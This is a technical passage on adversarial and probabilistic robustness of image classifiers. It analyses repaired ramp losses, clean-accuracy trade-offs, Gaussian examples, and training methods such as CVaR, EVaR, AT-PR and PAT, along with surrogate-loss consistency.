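Bungert and colleagues repair the loss by taking the larger of the clean loss and the relaxed loss for each example. Let c be 1 if the classifier is wrong on the unperturbed input and 0 otherwise. The repaired ramp loss is

$$\max\{c,\ \min(p/\rho,1)\} \;=\; c + (1-c)\,\min(p/\rho,1)$$

A misclassified input now has a loss of 1 even if the classifier is right on all its perturbations. A correctly classified input keeps its ordinary ramp loss. The average repaired loss is therefore the clean error plus a boundary term, which is positive only if some correctly classified inputs have a decision boundary within reach of their perturbations.

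The worst-case loss splits in the same way, into the clean and boundary error that TRADES uses. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2022), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, interpret the boundary error as a measure of the boundary's length. For a small radius, the inputs within that distance of the boundary form a thin strip along it, whose area is roughly its length times its width. A winding boundary therefore has a higher boundary error than a short one through equally dense data, and a constant classifier has no boundary error because it has no boundary.

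The repaired ramp loss has the same structure with a softer penalty. Minimising it is like ordinary training with an added penalty for decision boundary that runs close to the data. This lowers clean accuracy when a boundary that is shorter or farther from the data has a higher clean error but a lower total loss.

### The repaired loss is still learnable

The repaired loss jumps when the answer on the unperturbed input changes, so it is not a Lipschitz function of the margin, and the theorem of Raman and colleagues doesn't cover it directly. ERM still works, because the Rademacher complexity of a maximum is at most the sum of the two complexities. For any two numbers,

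$$\max(a,b) = \tfrac12\big(a+b+|a-b|\big)$$

The complexity of a + b is at most the sum of the complexities of the two loss classes. The absolute value is 1-Lipschitz, so by the contraction principle the complexity of |a − b| is also at most that sum. Adding half of each bound gives the result.

The clean loss is (1 − y·h(x))/2, so its complexity is half that of the classifiers. The relaxed loss contributes at most L times the bound on the classifiers' complexity. Repairing the loss therefore replaces L with L + 1/2 in the bound. For a ramp with ρ = 0.1, this factor rises from 5 to 5.5, which increases the leading term of the sample size by about 21%. For ρ = 0.01, the increase is about 2%. The repair affects the counting argument even less, since it only adds the clean input to each example's list of perturbations.

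For the ramp loss, a simpler method is to give the unperturbed input a probability w of at least ρ in μ. A clean error alone then brings the error share to at least ρ and the loss to 1, so the average ramp loss is an upper bound on the clean error. If the clean answer is right, the error share changes from p to (1 − w)p and the loss is min((1 − w)p/ρ, 1). This is the repaired ramp loss with tolerance ρ/(1 − w).

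The best choice is w = ρ. For a tolerance of 0.1, the repaired loss has w = ρ = 1/11, which gives L = 5.5, as before. It is an ordinary ramp loss with a different μ, so the theorem of Raman and colleagues applies unchanged.

Experiments with attacks instead of random noise suggest that giving clean images more weight raises clean accuracy, as expected. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes training on a random mixture of clean images and attacks of several strengths. On CIFAR-10, doubling a coefficient that sets the relative weight of clean images raised clean accuracy from 92.08% to 92.77% in a small network and from 94.19% to 94.56% in a larger one. Under the strongest attack, 8/255, adversarial accuracy rose from 43.45% to 44.85% in the small network and fell from 48.27% to 46.63% in the larger one.

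### A bound on the accuracy cost

Let h* be the classifier in the class with the lowest clean error, and let B(h*) be its boundary term. With high probability, ERM on the repaired loss returns a classifier ĥ with

$$\text{clean error}(\hat h)\;\le\;\text{repaired loss}(\hat h)\;\le\;\text{repaired loss}(h^*)+\varepsilon\;=\;\text{clean error}(h^*)+B(h^*)+\varepsilon$$

Here "repaired loss" means the true average. The cost in clean accuracy is at most B(h*) + ε, which depends on how close the most accurate classifier's decision boundary is to the data.

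For example, suppose the most accurate classifier is wrong on 5% of images and right on the other 95%. Among the images it gets right, it fails on 2% of random perturbations for 10% of all images, on 20% of perturbations for another 5%, and on none for the remaining 80%. With ρ = 0.1, the boundary term is 10% × 0.2 + 5% × 1 = 7%, so the learned classifier's clean error is at most 12% + ε. With ρ = 0.01, the 10% and 5% groups both count in full, and the bound rises to 20% + ε. If an attacker can fool the classifier on every image, the worst-case version of the bound is 100%.

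A smaller bound does not prove a smaller cost. Consider a class with only two classifiers:

| Classifier | Clean error | Boundary term, worst-case | Boundary term, ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 20% | 40% | 0% |

The total worst-case loss is 55% for A and 60% for B, so worst-case training chooses A. The total repaired ramp loss is 35% for A and 20% for B, so the ramp chooses B, whose clean error is four times that of A. B has very small holes near 40% of the images, which an attacker finds but random draws miss. So for arbitrary classes, relaxing the loss can raise the clean error.

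Minimising the ramp loss cannot give a higher clean error than minimising the worst-case loss if the ramp's boundary term is the same fraction of the worst-case one for every classifier. The two losses then differ only in how heavily they weight the same penalty. If the minimiser under the lighter weight had a higher clean error, it would need a smaller boundary term to make up for it. That difference would count even more under the heavier weight, so this classifier would have a lower total than the heavier loss's own minimiser, which is impossible. Proportionality is a strong assumption, but it holds approximately when perturbations are small.

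### Moving the tolerance between its extremes

Robey and colleagues introduced tolerances to move between ordinary and worst-case training. Bungert and colleagues examined whether the ramp loss connects the two.

As ρ goes to 0, the lowest achievable average ramp loss tends to the lowest achievable worst-case loss, with or without the repair. The theorem requires μ to cover the whole perturbation ball, as the uniform distribution does, and lets the learner choose any measurable decision region. The result can fail for a smaller class of classifiers. Suppose every classifier in the class fails at a single point near each of a third of the examples. The average ramp loss is then 0 for every positive ρ, while the worst-case loss is 1/3. A learner that can choose any region can remove these isolated failures without changing any error share, so the two minima agree.

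The classifiers that achieve the minimum may still differ, as in the three-point example on a line from the discussion of μ. The repair doesn't help there, because the repaired loss counts the clean error at the middle point but not the attack that moves a different data point onto it. Bungert and colleagues prove that this problem does not arise if μ gives positive probability to every region within reach that contains data. In that case, if the minimisers converge as ρ shrinks, they converge to a worst-case minimiser.

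As ρ grows and the loss becomes more lenient, only the repaired version recovers ordinary training. For ρ above 1, the ramp never reaches its flat part and equals p/ρ. Without the repair, the total is then the average-case loss divided by ρ, which has the same minimiser for every such ρ and tends to 0 for every classifier. With the repair, the total is the clean error plus 1/ρ times a boundary term that does not depend on ρ, so it tends to the clean error.

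Here the penalties are exactly proportional, so raising ρ beyond 1 cannot increase the clean error of the best classifier. This is not guaranteed when ρ is below 1, because different parts of the ramp become flat for different examples.

### What a small perturbation costs per unit of boundary

For very small perturbations, the price of boundary can be worked out. Bungert and colleagues prove that, for a fixed classifier with a smooth boundary, the boundary term divided by the radius tends to a multiple of the boundary's length, weighted by the density of the data. When the noise is the same in every direction, the multiplier is a single constant:

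$$\sigma = \int_0^1 \Psi\big(\text{share of the unit ball beyond a flat boundary at distance } s\big)\,ds$$

Ψ(p) is the loss at error share p. For the worst-case loss, σ is 1. For the ramp with ρ below 1/2, the integral equals the average distance, in units of the radius, that the most dangerous fraction ρ of perturbations move towards the boundary. This average is also a CVaR, of the distance moved.

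| Loss | σ in the plane | σ in 3,072 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | 1 | 1 |
| Ramp, ρ = 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.048 |
| Ramp, ρ = 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.032 |
| Average-case (ρ = 1) | 0.21 | 0.007 |

In two dimensions, a ramp with ρ = 0.01 penalises the decision boundary almost as heavily as the worst-case loss does. In 3,072 dimensions, its penalty is about a twentieth as large, the same as for a worst-case loss with a twentieth of the radius. Dimension matters far more than the tolerance ρ, since reducing ρ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises σ by only half.

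The limit theorem holds for each fixed classifier. Bungert and colleagues leave open whether the best classifiers also converge, so the table supports a prediction about the drop in clean accuracy but doesn't prove it. The Gaussian model of Robey and colleagues allows an exact check.

### Two bell-shaped classes

In this model, the inputs of class +1 form a round Gaussian cloud with standard deviation 1 around a point m, and those of class −1 form an identical cloud around −m. A share π of the inputs belongs to class +1. Perturbations are uniform in a Euclidean ball of radius ε smaller than the length of m. Robey and colleagues prove that the best linear classifier under the threshold loss, for tolerances up to 1/2, is

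$$h(x)=\mathrm{sign}\Big(x\cdot m\,\Big(1-\frac{v}{\|m\|}\Big)-\frac{q}{2}\Big),\qquad q=\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

Here v is the distance from the centre of the ball to a hyperplane that cuts off a fraction ρ of its volume. For ρ = 1/2 the hyperplane passes through the centre, so v = 0 and the formula gives the best clean classifier (the Bayes classifier). For ρ = 0 it only touches the ball, so v = ε and the formula gives the best linear classifier under attack. In between, v is about ε·z/√d, where z is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability ρ.

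Suppose the class mean has length 2, the radius is 1, d = 3,072 and ρ = 0.01. Then z = 2.33, √d = 55.4 and v = 0.042. Only the position along the line through the two centres matters, and the centres lie at −2 and +2 on that line.

If the classes are equally common, q is 0 and all three rules predict the nearer centre. This prediction is wrong on a clean input when noise pushes the input more than 2 standard deviations toward the other centre, which happens 2.3% of the time. Under the threshold loss, an input within 0.042 of the boundary also counts as an error, so the margin is 1.958 and the loss is 2.5%. Under attack, the margin is 1 and the loss is 15.9%.

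When 90% of inputs are in class +1, q is −2.20. The cutoff is −0.549 for the Bayes rule, −0.561 for the threshold-loss rule and −1.099 for the adversarial rule.

| Rule (90/10 split) | Clean error | Threshold loss, ρ = 0.01 | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 1.2% | 1.3% | 8.7% |
| Best for the threshold loss | 1.2% | 1.3% | 8.6% |
| Best under attack | 1.9% | 2.1% | 7.0% |

The adversarial rule has a lower worst-case loss because it moves the boundary away from the common class and into the rare one. It misclassifies 18% of clean inputs from the rare class, compared with 7% for the Bayes rule. The rule for the threshold loss makes only about four more clean errors per million inputs than the Bayes rule.

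Robey and colleagues compare the lowest threshold loss with the lowest clean error. The gap between them shrinks in proportion to 1/√d for any ρ above 0, but does not vanish for ρ = 0. They conclude that probabilistic robustness removes the trade-off in high dimensions. But this gap does not measure lost clean accuracy. With balanced classes, the gap under attack is 13.6 points, although the adversarial rule is also the Bayes rule and so loses no clean accuracy. With the 90/10 split, adversarial robustness lowers clean accuracy by 0.7 points.

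Their proposition concerns the threshold loss, which isn't Lipschitz, but its conclusion also holds for the ramp loss. The ramp loss with tolerance ρ is the average of the threshold losses at all tolerances between 0 and ρ. With balanced classes, the best linear classifier is the same at every tolerance, so it is also the best for the ramp loss. The average of the corresponding distances v is 0.048, the value of σ in the table above, and the lowest ramp loss is again about 2.5%.

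### The same calculation from the attacker's side

The drop in clean accuracy disappears because random perturbations hardly move an input towards the boundary. In 3,072 dimensions, a random perturbation of radius 1 typically moves the input by about 0.018 in the direction of the boundary, while an attacker moves it by 1. The rule for the threshold loss therefore protects only against shifts of up to 0.042. This is consistent with the worst-case column of the table, where the relaxed rule reduces the loss under attack by 0.1 points and the adversarial rule reduces it by 1.7.

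By the same formula, the best rule for the threshold loss at radius 1 is identical to the best adversarial rule at radius 0.042, so it has the same clean accuracy and the same accuracy under any attack. The ramp's best cutoff also corresponds to some adversarial radius. In this model, therefore, a relaxed loss cannot achieve a better combination of clean and adversarial accuracy than adversarial training with a suitably smaller radius. The threshold loss with ρ = 0.01 would need a noise radius of about 24 to produce the adversarial rule for radius 1.

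Reducing the tolerance doesn't change this in practice. With ρ equal to one in a million, v is still only 0.086 and the threshold loss for balanced classes is 2.8%. Reaching half the radius would take a tolerance below 10^−190. The jump at ρ = 0 is mathematically real, but the loss stays small at every tolerance that anyone could estimate by sampling. The effect is less extreme in lower dimensions. For d = 100 and ρ = 0.01, the threshold loss is just under 4%.

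If the goal is reliability under random noise, the relaxed loss improves on adversarial training here, with a threshold loss of 1.3% against 2.1% and a clean error of 1.2% against 1.9%. But the Bayes rule does equally well. In this model, ordinary training already gives almost all the available robustness to random perturbations.

Robustness can also reduce clean accuracy by changing the direction along which a classifier separates the classes, although only the cutoff moves when the class clouds and perturbation balls are both round. Suppose two balanced classes have two independent Gaussian features with standard deviation 1 and class averages of ±2 and ±0.5, and an attacker can shift each feature by up to 0.5. The best clean rule uses both features and has an error of 2.0%. The attacker can cancel the weak feature completely, so the best robust linear rule uses only the strong one. This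 raises the clean error to 2.3% but lowers the error under attack from 7.3% to 6.7%.

The theorem in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* depends on the same effect. Its proof shows that the weights of the best robust rule are not a multiple of the best clean weights. Because the best clean rule is unique, the robust rule must have higher clean error. A relaxed loss can reduce this extra error, but only by giving weight to features that an attacker can reverse.

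### Flexible classifiers and small radii

Linear classifiers have few ways to be both accurate and robust. Morris and colleagues mention a result by Nakkiran for a particular problem in which

$$(\text{robust error}) + (\text{clean error})^{\gamma} \ge 1$$

for every linear classifier and some positive γ. As the clean error approaches 0, the robust error must approach 1.

For classifiers of any shape, the theorem of Morris and colleagues keeps the robust boundary within a distance of order ε of the ideal one, or √ε if the ideal boundary has corners. Moving the boundary away from the ideal one raises the clean error by the difference between the two class densities, integrated over the region that changes sides. The densities are equal at the ideal boundary, and under the theorem's conditions their difference grows at most in proportion to the distance from it. If the boundary moves by at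 most δ, the width of the region and the density difference within it are both at most of order δ, so the clean error rises by at most order δ². Within a bounded region, the rise is therefore at most a constant times ε² for a smooth ideal boundary and a constant times ε for one with corners.

In the Gaussian model with the 90/10 split, the adversarial rule accordingly lowers clean accuracy by 0.70 points at radius 1, 0.09 at radius 0.5 and about 0.02 at radius 0.25. A ramp loss in high dimensions acts like a worst-case loss with a much smaller radius, so by the quadratic rule it should lower accuracy even less. With σ = 0.048, the drop should be about 0.002 times that of the worst-case loss. This is an extrapolation, because the theorem of Morris and colleagues covers only the worst-case loss.

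The theorem is a large improvement on an earlier one by Morris and Murray, in which the distance was of order ε^(1/(d+2)). With ε = 0.01 and d = 3,072, that expression is 0.998, so the bound was almost uninformative, while √ε is 0.1 and ε is 0.01. The new result is still limited for images. Its constant typically grows with the dimension, linearly in the smooth case, so with thousands of pixels the bound may be too large to be informative. The finite-sample version also needs at least about ε^(−1.5d) examples, which is 10^15 for d = 10 and ε = 0.1, and a number with thousands of digits for photographs.

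### When the classes are well separated

All the drops in clean accuracy above occur because inputs of different classes can lie close together or because the classifiers considered are too simple. Otherwise, robustness need not reduce clean accuracy. Suppose every healthy patient has a temperature of at most 37.4°C, every feverish patient has at least 38.0°C, and the thermometer can be off by up to 0.2°C. A cutoff of 37.7°C then classifies every patient correctly, whatever the thermometer's error.

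Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) prove the general version in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. If inputs of different classes are always at least 2r apart, the rule that assigns each input to the nearest class is correct after any perturbation of size up to r, because the perturbed input is at most r from the correct class and at least r from every other class. They also show that this rule comes from rounding a score with a slope of at most 1/r around the data, so it is Lipschitz in the same sense that a network can be.

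They then measured how far apart the classes are in four image collections, using the largest change in any pixel as the distance.

| Data set | Usual attack radius | Smallest distance between training images of different classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

Every distance is more than twice the attack radius, as the theorem requires. For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, Yang and colleagues first removed a few duplicates with conflicting labels and a few very noisy images. Distances from test images to training images of other classes were at least as large.

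If the classes are separated and the set of classifiers is rich enough, the lowest worst-case loss is 0. Every loss between the average and the worst case, including the ramp and its repaired version, then also has a lowest value of 0. By the bound above, ERM on the repaired ramp loss has a clean error of at most ε. The unrepaired ramp has no such guarantee, because a classifier that is wrong at exactly the original images minimises it just as well as one that makes no errors.

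Real networks do not come close to this ideal. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports clean accuracies between 50% and 84% for robust ImageNet models, against 93.58% for the ordinary reference model. A substantial gap remained between robust and ordinary networks of the same architecture.

Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to training methods. The three most robust methods they tested, including adversarial training and TRADES, were much less accurate on test images than on training images. Adding dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of the network during training, narrowed this difference for two of the methods and raised both clean and adversarial accuracy on the test set. Their separation result is also limited evidence, because they measured distances in samples and the nearest-class rule requires knowing every possible image of each class, which no learner does.

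A shortage of data can block robustness even when a perfect classifier exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this for a family of data distributions in which the sign of one input coordinate always equals the label. A learner can find a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy, and for each distribution some classifier also has 100% robust accuracy, but the learner needs more data to find the robust one. The theorem concerns robustness to every allowed perturbation, so it leaves open whether the smaller amount of data would be enough to learn the weaker robustness that a ramp loss rewards.

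## Training a network on a relaxed loss

ERM with a ramp loss has good guarantees, but nobody can run it directly on a neural network. Training moves the weights against the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each weight. A computer estimates the error share p by drawing perturbations and counting mistakes, and a small change in the weights almost never changes the count. Suppose four perturbed readings of the feverish patient at 37.9 are 37.75, 37.85, 37.95 and 38.05. Raising the cutoff from 37.80 to 37.81 raises the exact error share from 25% to 27.5%, but one of the four readings is wrong at either cutoff, so the gradient of the count is zero. Training therefore needs a substitute for the count.

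### Cross-entropy in place of errors

An image network outputs a probability for each label. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct label, so it is 0.11 at 90%, 0.69 at 50% and 4.6 at 1%. It changes smoothly with the weights even when the predicted label stays the same. Robey and colleagues use it in place of the 0–1 loss and keep the average over the worst share ρ of perturbations (CVaR):

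$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\alpha}\Big\{\alpha+\tfrac1\rho\,\mathbb{E}_{g\sim\mu}\big[(\ell(\theta;g(x),y)-\alpha)_+\big]\Big\}\Big]$$

With the 0–1 loss as ℓ, the part in square brackets is the ramp loss.

A low value of this objective still guarantees a low ramp loss. If the network misclassifies a perturbed image, it gives another label at least as much probability as the correct one. The correct label then has a probability of at most 50%, so the cross-entropy is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The cross-entropy divided by ln 2 is therefore at least the 0–1 loss, and the same is true of their averages over the worst perturbations. For example, if the average CVaR is 0.069, the average ramp loss is at most 0.1.

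The learnability theorem of Raman and colleagues does not automatically apply to a network trained on the CVaR of cross-entropy, because it covers losses that depend on the classifier only through the margin t. If one network gives the correct label a probability of 51% on every perturbation and another gives it 99%, both have a margin of 1, but their CVaRs are 0.67 and 0.01. Cross-entropy is also unbounded, while the proof requires a bounded loss. A similar theorem for this loss would have to bound the complexity of the network's probabilities, not just of its labels. Even then, it would guarantee a CVaR close to the lowest in the class, and the network with the lowest CVaR need not have the lowest ramp loss.

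*PRBench* instead considers how much the trained network changes when one training example changes. It assumes that the ordinary loss has a bounded slope in the weights, which is another use of "Lipschitz", and that its gradient changes at a bounded rate. According to its Proposition 1, the CVaR objective then has both properties too, and *PRBench* uses this to explain why CVaR training has a smaller gap between training and test robustness than adversarial training. But the proposition can't hold for every tolerance ρ. Suppose ρ is 1/2 and two equally likely perturbations have losses 5 + w and 5 − w, where w is a weight. Both losses are linear in w, but the CVaR is the larger of the two, 5 + |w|, and its gradient jumps from −1 to 1 at w = 0. The explanation needs at least an extra condition on ρ or μ.

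### The algorithm, one step at a time

Robey and colleagues process the training images in small groups called mini-batches. Each image has its own cut-off α, which separates the worst losses from the rest. For each mini-batch, the algorithm does the following:

1. Draw M perturbations of each image from μ and compute the cross-entropy on each.
2. Compute the slope of the objective in α, which is g = 1 − (number of losses at or above α)/(ρM), and change α to α − ηg, where η is a step size.
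3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until there have been T rounds, with fresh perturbations each time.
4. Add up the amounts by which the last M losses exceed α, divide by ρM, average over the mini-batch, and move the weights against the gradient of the result.

When more than a fraction ρ of the losses are at or above α, the slope is negative and α rises; when fewer are, α falls. It settles at the value at risk, the level that a fraction ρ of the losses lies above.

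Suppose M = 5, ρ = 0.4 and η = 1, and the five losses are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.2 and 2.0. Then ρM = 2, so the worst share is two losses. If α starts at 0, all five losses are above it, the slope is 1 − 5/2 = −1.5, and α rises to 1.5. The table continues the calculation with the same five losses, although the real algorithm would draw new ones.

| Step | α before | Losses at or above α | Slope g | α after |
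|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |

At α = 1, the two largest losses, 1.2 and 2.0, exceed the cut-off by 0.2 and 1.0. The sum of these excesses divided by 2 is 0.6, and adding α gives 1.6, the average of the two losses. The weight update uses the average of the gradients of these two losses, and the other three perturbations have no effect. If the algorithm had stopped after one step, at α = 1.5, only the loss of 2.0 would have contributed.

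This method is attractive because its inner problem is easy to solve. α is a single number, and the objective is convex in α for any network, whereas an attacker has to search thousands of pixel values and the search can get stuck. With one fixed set of draws, the iteration would be unnecessary, since sorting the losses and averaging the largest ρM of them gives the same answer. Fresh draws let α reflect more perturbations than the M in the final update.

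### Choosing M, T and ρ

Robey and colleagues tried 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 for both the number of draws, M, and the number of inner steps, T. They used M = 20 because more draws made the networks more robust. More than ten inner steps brought no significant improvement. With M = 20 and T = 10, each update evaluates the network 200 times per image, mostly without computing gradients, whereas a ten-step attack needs about 11 evaluations, all with gradients.

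More draws help because a CVaR estimated from a few draws is too low on average. Suppose a network fails on 10% of an image's perturbations and ρ is 0.1, so that the ramp loss is 1. The estimate averages 0.10 with one draw, 0.41 with five, 0.74 with 20 and 0.88 with 100. With a single draw, the method is the same as training on random perturbations, whatever the value of ρ. The strictness of the training therefore depends on the number of draws, M, as well as on ρ.

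When ρ is at most 1/M, the worst fraction ρ of the M draws contains at most one draw, and the sampled objective is lowest when α equals the largest of the M losses. With M = 20, the tolerances 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001 therefore all give the same minimized objective, the largest loss among 20 random perturbations. At ρ = 0.01, we would need 2,000 draws per image to have 20 in the worst fraction.

A small ρ also makes α unstable. The slope g lies between 1 − 1/ρ and 1, so at ρ = 0.01 and η = 1, α can rise by 99 in one step but fall by only 1. If α starts at 0, the first step raises it to 99, and nine more steps bring it down to 90. No realistic loss is that large, so the image then has no influence on the weights. The pseudocode does not specify the starting value of α, so this is only a possible cause of the instability that Robey and colleagues suspect at small ρ. Bungert and colleagues reduced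 η from 1 to 0.1 in their MNIST experiment with ρ = 0.01, which would reduce the first jump to 9.9.

Robey and colleagues chose ρ by cross-validation from eight values between 0.01 and 4. To their surprise, larger values tended to give higher quantile accuracy, the share of examples that the network gets right on at least 1 − ρ of random perturbations. But when ρ is above 1, the method becomes average-case training, as with the unrepaired ramp loss, because the cut-off α keeps falling until every loss exceeds it. With ρ = 4, the algorithm in effect trains on random perturbations at a quarter of the learning rate. If cross-validation selects such a value, good results are not evidence that concentrating on the worst perturbations helps.

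### Keeping the unaltered image in the loss

To train a network on their repaired loss, Bungert and colleagues use cross-entropy in both of its parts:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max\big\{\ell(\theta;x,y),\;\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho\big(\ell(\theta;g(x),y)\big)\big\}\Big]$$

Both terms are on the same scale, so this version needs no extra weight to balance them. The algorithm adjusts α as before, estimates the CVaR from the last M draws and compares it with the clean loss. In the example with five losses, the estimate is 1.6. If the clean loss is 0.4, the algorithm updates the network's weights using the CVaR gradient. If it is 1.9, the algorithm uses only the gradient of the clean loss.

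The clean term rarely matters when the loss varies gently around an image. If the loss is convex in the pixel values near the image and μ is symmetric, the average loss over perturbations is at least the clean loss, and the CVaR is at least that average. The clean loss can exceed the CVaR only where the loss has a local bump at the unaltered image, which is the case the method targets.

Bungert and colleagues prove that, in the limit of small ρ, the exact minimiser of the repaired 0–1 objective never misclassifies an image if it classifies almost all of that image's perturbations correctly. But the networks they trained this way still misclassified such images, and they found no strong evidence that this happened less often than with the original method. They attribute this to sampling error in the CVaR. A badly estimated α can also make the comparison with the clean loss fail. If α is stuck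 at 90, the estimated CVaR is also about 90, so the algorithm selects the CVaR gradient, which is zero. It would then ignore a misclassified image even though its clean loss is high.

### Training on one random perturbation

The alternative that needs the least computation is to minimise the average loss over perturbations. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) shows that one random perturbation per image is often enough. A single perturbation gives a poor estimate for one image, but the errors cancel over a large data set, and a few fragile images account for most of the total. Training then takes no more computation than usual. This method depends on the objective being an average, so it doesn't work for CVaR.

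Wang and colleagues prefer an average because judging a network by what an attacker could do can be misleading when perturbations are accidental. They describe a medical imaging network that resists every attack on 80% of images but is often fooled by random noise on the other 20%. A network that is right on 95% of random perturbations overall would be preferable, even if an attacker could fool it on many more images. They say explicitly that this is not a method for learning adversarially robust networks.

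### Entropic value at risk

CVaR ignores every perturbation outside the worst share. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PRASS*, replace it with entropic value at risk (EVaR), which uses the losses of all perturbations:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\rho(Z)=\inf_{\tau>0}\;\frac1\tau\ln\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\tau Z}\big]}{\rho}$$

The entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) is the tilted loss plus ln(1/ρ)/τ, minimised over the tilt τ. The user chooses the tolerance ρ, and the minimisation finds τ. *PRBench* groups the method with CVaR because both estimate the risk from random draws in the same way.

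EVaR is stricter than CVaR at the same tolerance. For the 0–1 loss with ρ = 0.1, a failure share of 1% gives a CVaR (the ramp loss) of 0.1 and an EVaR of 0.64. Even a failure share of one in a million gives an EVaR of about 0.2. EVaR's slope is infinite at a failure share of zero, so it is not a Lipschitz function of the margin, and the theorem of Raman and colleagues doesn't cover it even for classifiers that output only labels. Training can't enforce this extra strictness, because 20 random draws will almost never include a one-in-a-million failure.

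### Attacking the widest region of errors

Adversarial training looks for the perturbation with the highest loss, which may lie in a tiny region that random perturbations almost never hit. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness*, instead look for the middle of the widest region of errors. Their method, AT-PR, solves

$$\max_{\delta}\;k\quad\text{such that the network misclassifies every input within distance } k \text{ of } x+\delta$$

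and then trains the network on the resulting x + δ. The idea is that correcting the widest region removes the largest share of errors.

Suppose an image can move along a line from −1 to 1. The network is wrong between 0.90 and 0.91, where its loss reaches 5, and between −0.8 and −0.4, where its loss reaches 1. An ordinary attack finds the narrow region, and correcting it lowers the share of the line where the network is wrong from 20.5% to 20%. AT-PR, with k = 0.2, chooses the point −0.6, and correcting the region around it lowers that share from 20.5% to 0.5%.

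Nobody can do this search exactly for a deep network, and *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) names faster algorithms for it as an important research direction. According to *PRBench*, AT-PR runs projected gradient descent (PGD) from several starting points. PGD is an attack that repeatedly moves an image in the direction of higher loss while keeping it inside the perturbation set. AT-PR then explores the decision boundary around the adversarial examples PGD found and keeps the example with the widest region of errors. AT-PR is therefore a very compute-intensive form of adversarial training, even though its goal is robustness to random perturbations.

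### Probabilistic adversarial training

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (PAT) starts from a lower bound on the probability that the network is right after Gaussian noise. The paper states the bound with a measure of the distance between two probability distributions, but the terms cancel and leave

$$\Pr(\text{correct})\;\ge\;1-\frac{\text{average cross-entropy under the noise}}{\text{smallest cross-entropy of any misclassified input}}$$

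The denominator is at least 0.69, for the same reason as before. For a fixed denominator, raising the bound means minimising the average loss under random noise, which is the objective Wang and colleagues use.

PAT differs from their method in how it samples. It draws perturbed images x′ with probability density proportional to exp(c₂ℓ(x′) − c₁‖x′ − x‖²), so images that are close to the original and have a high loss are drawn more often. To correct for this, it weights each sample by exp(−c₂ℓ), which gives the samples with the highest loss the least weight. The paper proves that with many samples per image, the weighted gradient converges to the gradient of the average loss under the noise, so PAT still has an average-case objective even though its samples are adversarial.

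In practice, PAT draws one perturbation per image and applies the weights across the different images in a mini-batch. With c₂ = 0.42, as in the experiments, an image with a loss of 5 would have only 19% of the weight of an image with a loss of 1, and the images with the highest losses would have almost no weight. The paper therefore replaces c₂ in the weights with β = 0.001, which raises the figure to 99.6%. It proves that, for large mini-batches, the method then follows the gradient of a tilted loss with tilt c₂ − β = 0.419, averaged over the images with somewhat less weight on the vulnerable ones. This version of PAT therefore belongs to the same family as the relaxed losses. But in most of the paper's comparisons, removing the weights makes networks less robust to random perturbations, which is hard to explain when the weights are so nearly equal.

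The proofs assume an exact sampler, but the settings in the experiments are far from this. PAT samples with Langevin dynamics, which alternates gradient steps with random noise. For a step size of 0.3, the noise should have a standard deviation of √0.6 ≈ 0.77, but the experiments use 0.001. This almost removes the randomness, so each run should end close to a point that balances a high loss against a short distance. PAT as implemented is therefore probably closer to training against an attack with a distance penalty than to minimizing the tilted loss in the theorem.

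### Which differentiable losses agree with the robust 0–1 loss

Adversarial training also replaces the 0–1 loss with cross-entropy, and more data cannot guarantee that minimizing cross-entropy also minimizes the 0–1 loss. A substitute loss is called consistent if any sequence of classifiers that brings it to its lowest possible value does the same for the true loss. Cross-entropy is consistent for ordinary classification error, but an example with a single image shows that it is not consistent for the worst-case loss.

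Suppose half of an image's labelers call it +1 and half call it −1. The network gives each input a score s and outputs the sign of the score. A network that outputs the same label on the whole perturbation set has a worst-case loss of 1/2, the lowest possible. A network that outputs both labels somewhere in the set has a loss of 1, because an attacker can fool it whichever label is correct. The cross-entropy for label y is φ(ys) = ln(1 + e^(−ys)), and its average over the two labels reaches its minimum, ln 2 ≈ 0.6931, when the score is 0 everywhere. If the score is instead 0.001 on half of the perturbation set and −0.001 on the other half, the cross-entropy at the worst perturbation is 0.6936, close to the minimum, but the worst-case loss is 1.

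Calibration is similar to consistency, but it applies to one input at a time. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, proved that no convex loss is calibrated for linear classifiers under attack. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, extended this result to other common classes of classifiers and showed that a calibrated loss can still be inconsistent under attack.

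Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification*, settled the question for classifiers of any shape. A decreasing loss φ, applied to the worst perturbation, is consistent for every data distribution exactly when

$$\min_s\;\tfrac12\big[\varphi(s)+\varphi(-s)\big]\;<\;\varphi(0)$$

A convex loss can't satisfy this, because the average of φ(s) and φ(−s) is never below φ(0). The ramp φ(s) = min(1, max(0, 1 − s/κ)), with width κ > 0, satisfies it. A score of 0 has a loss of 1 for either label, while a score of κ has a loss of 0 for one label and 1 for the other, an average of 1/2. In the example with the ambiguous image, a score that changes sign within the perturbation set has a loss of 1, so minimising the ramp loss produces a network with a constant output.

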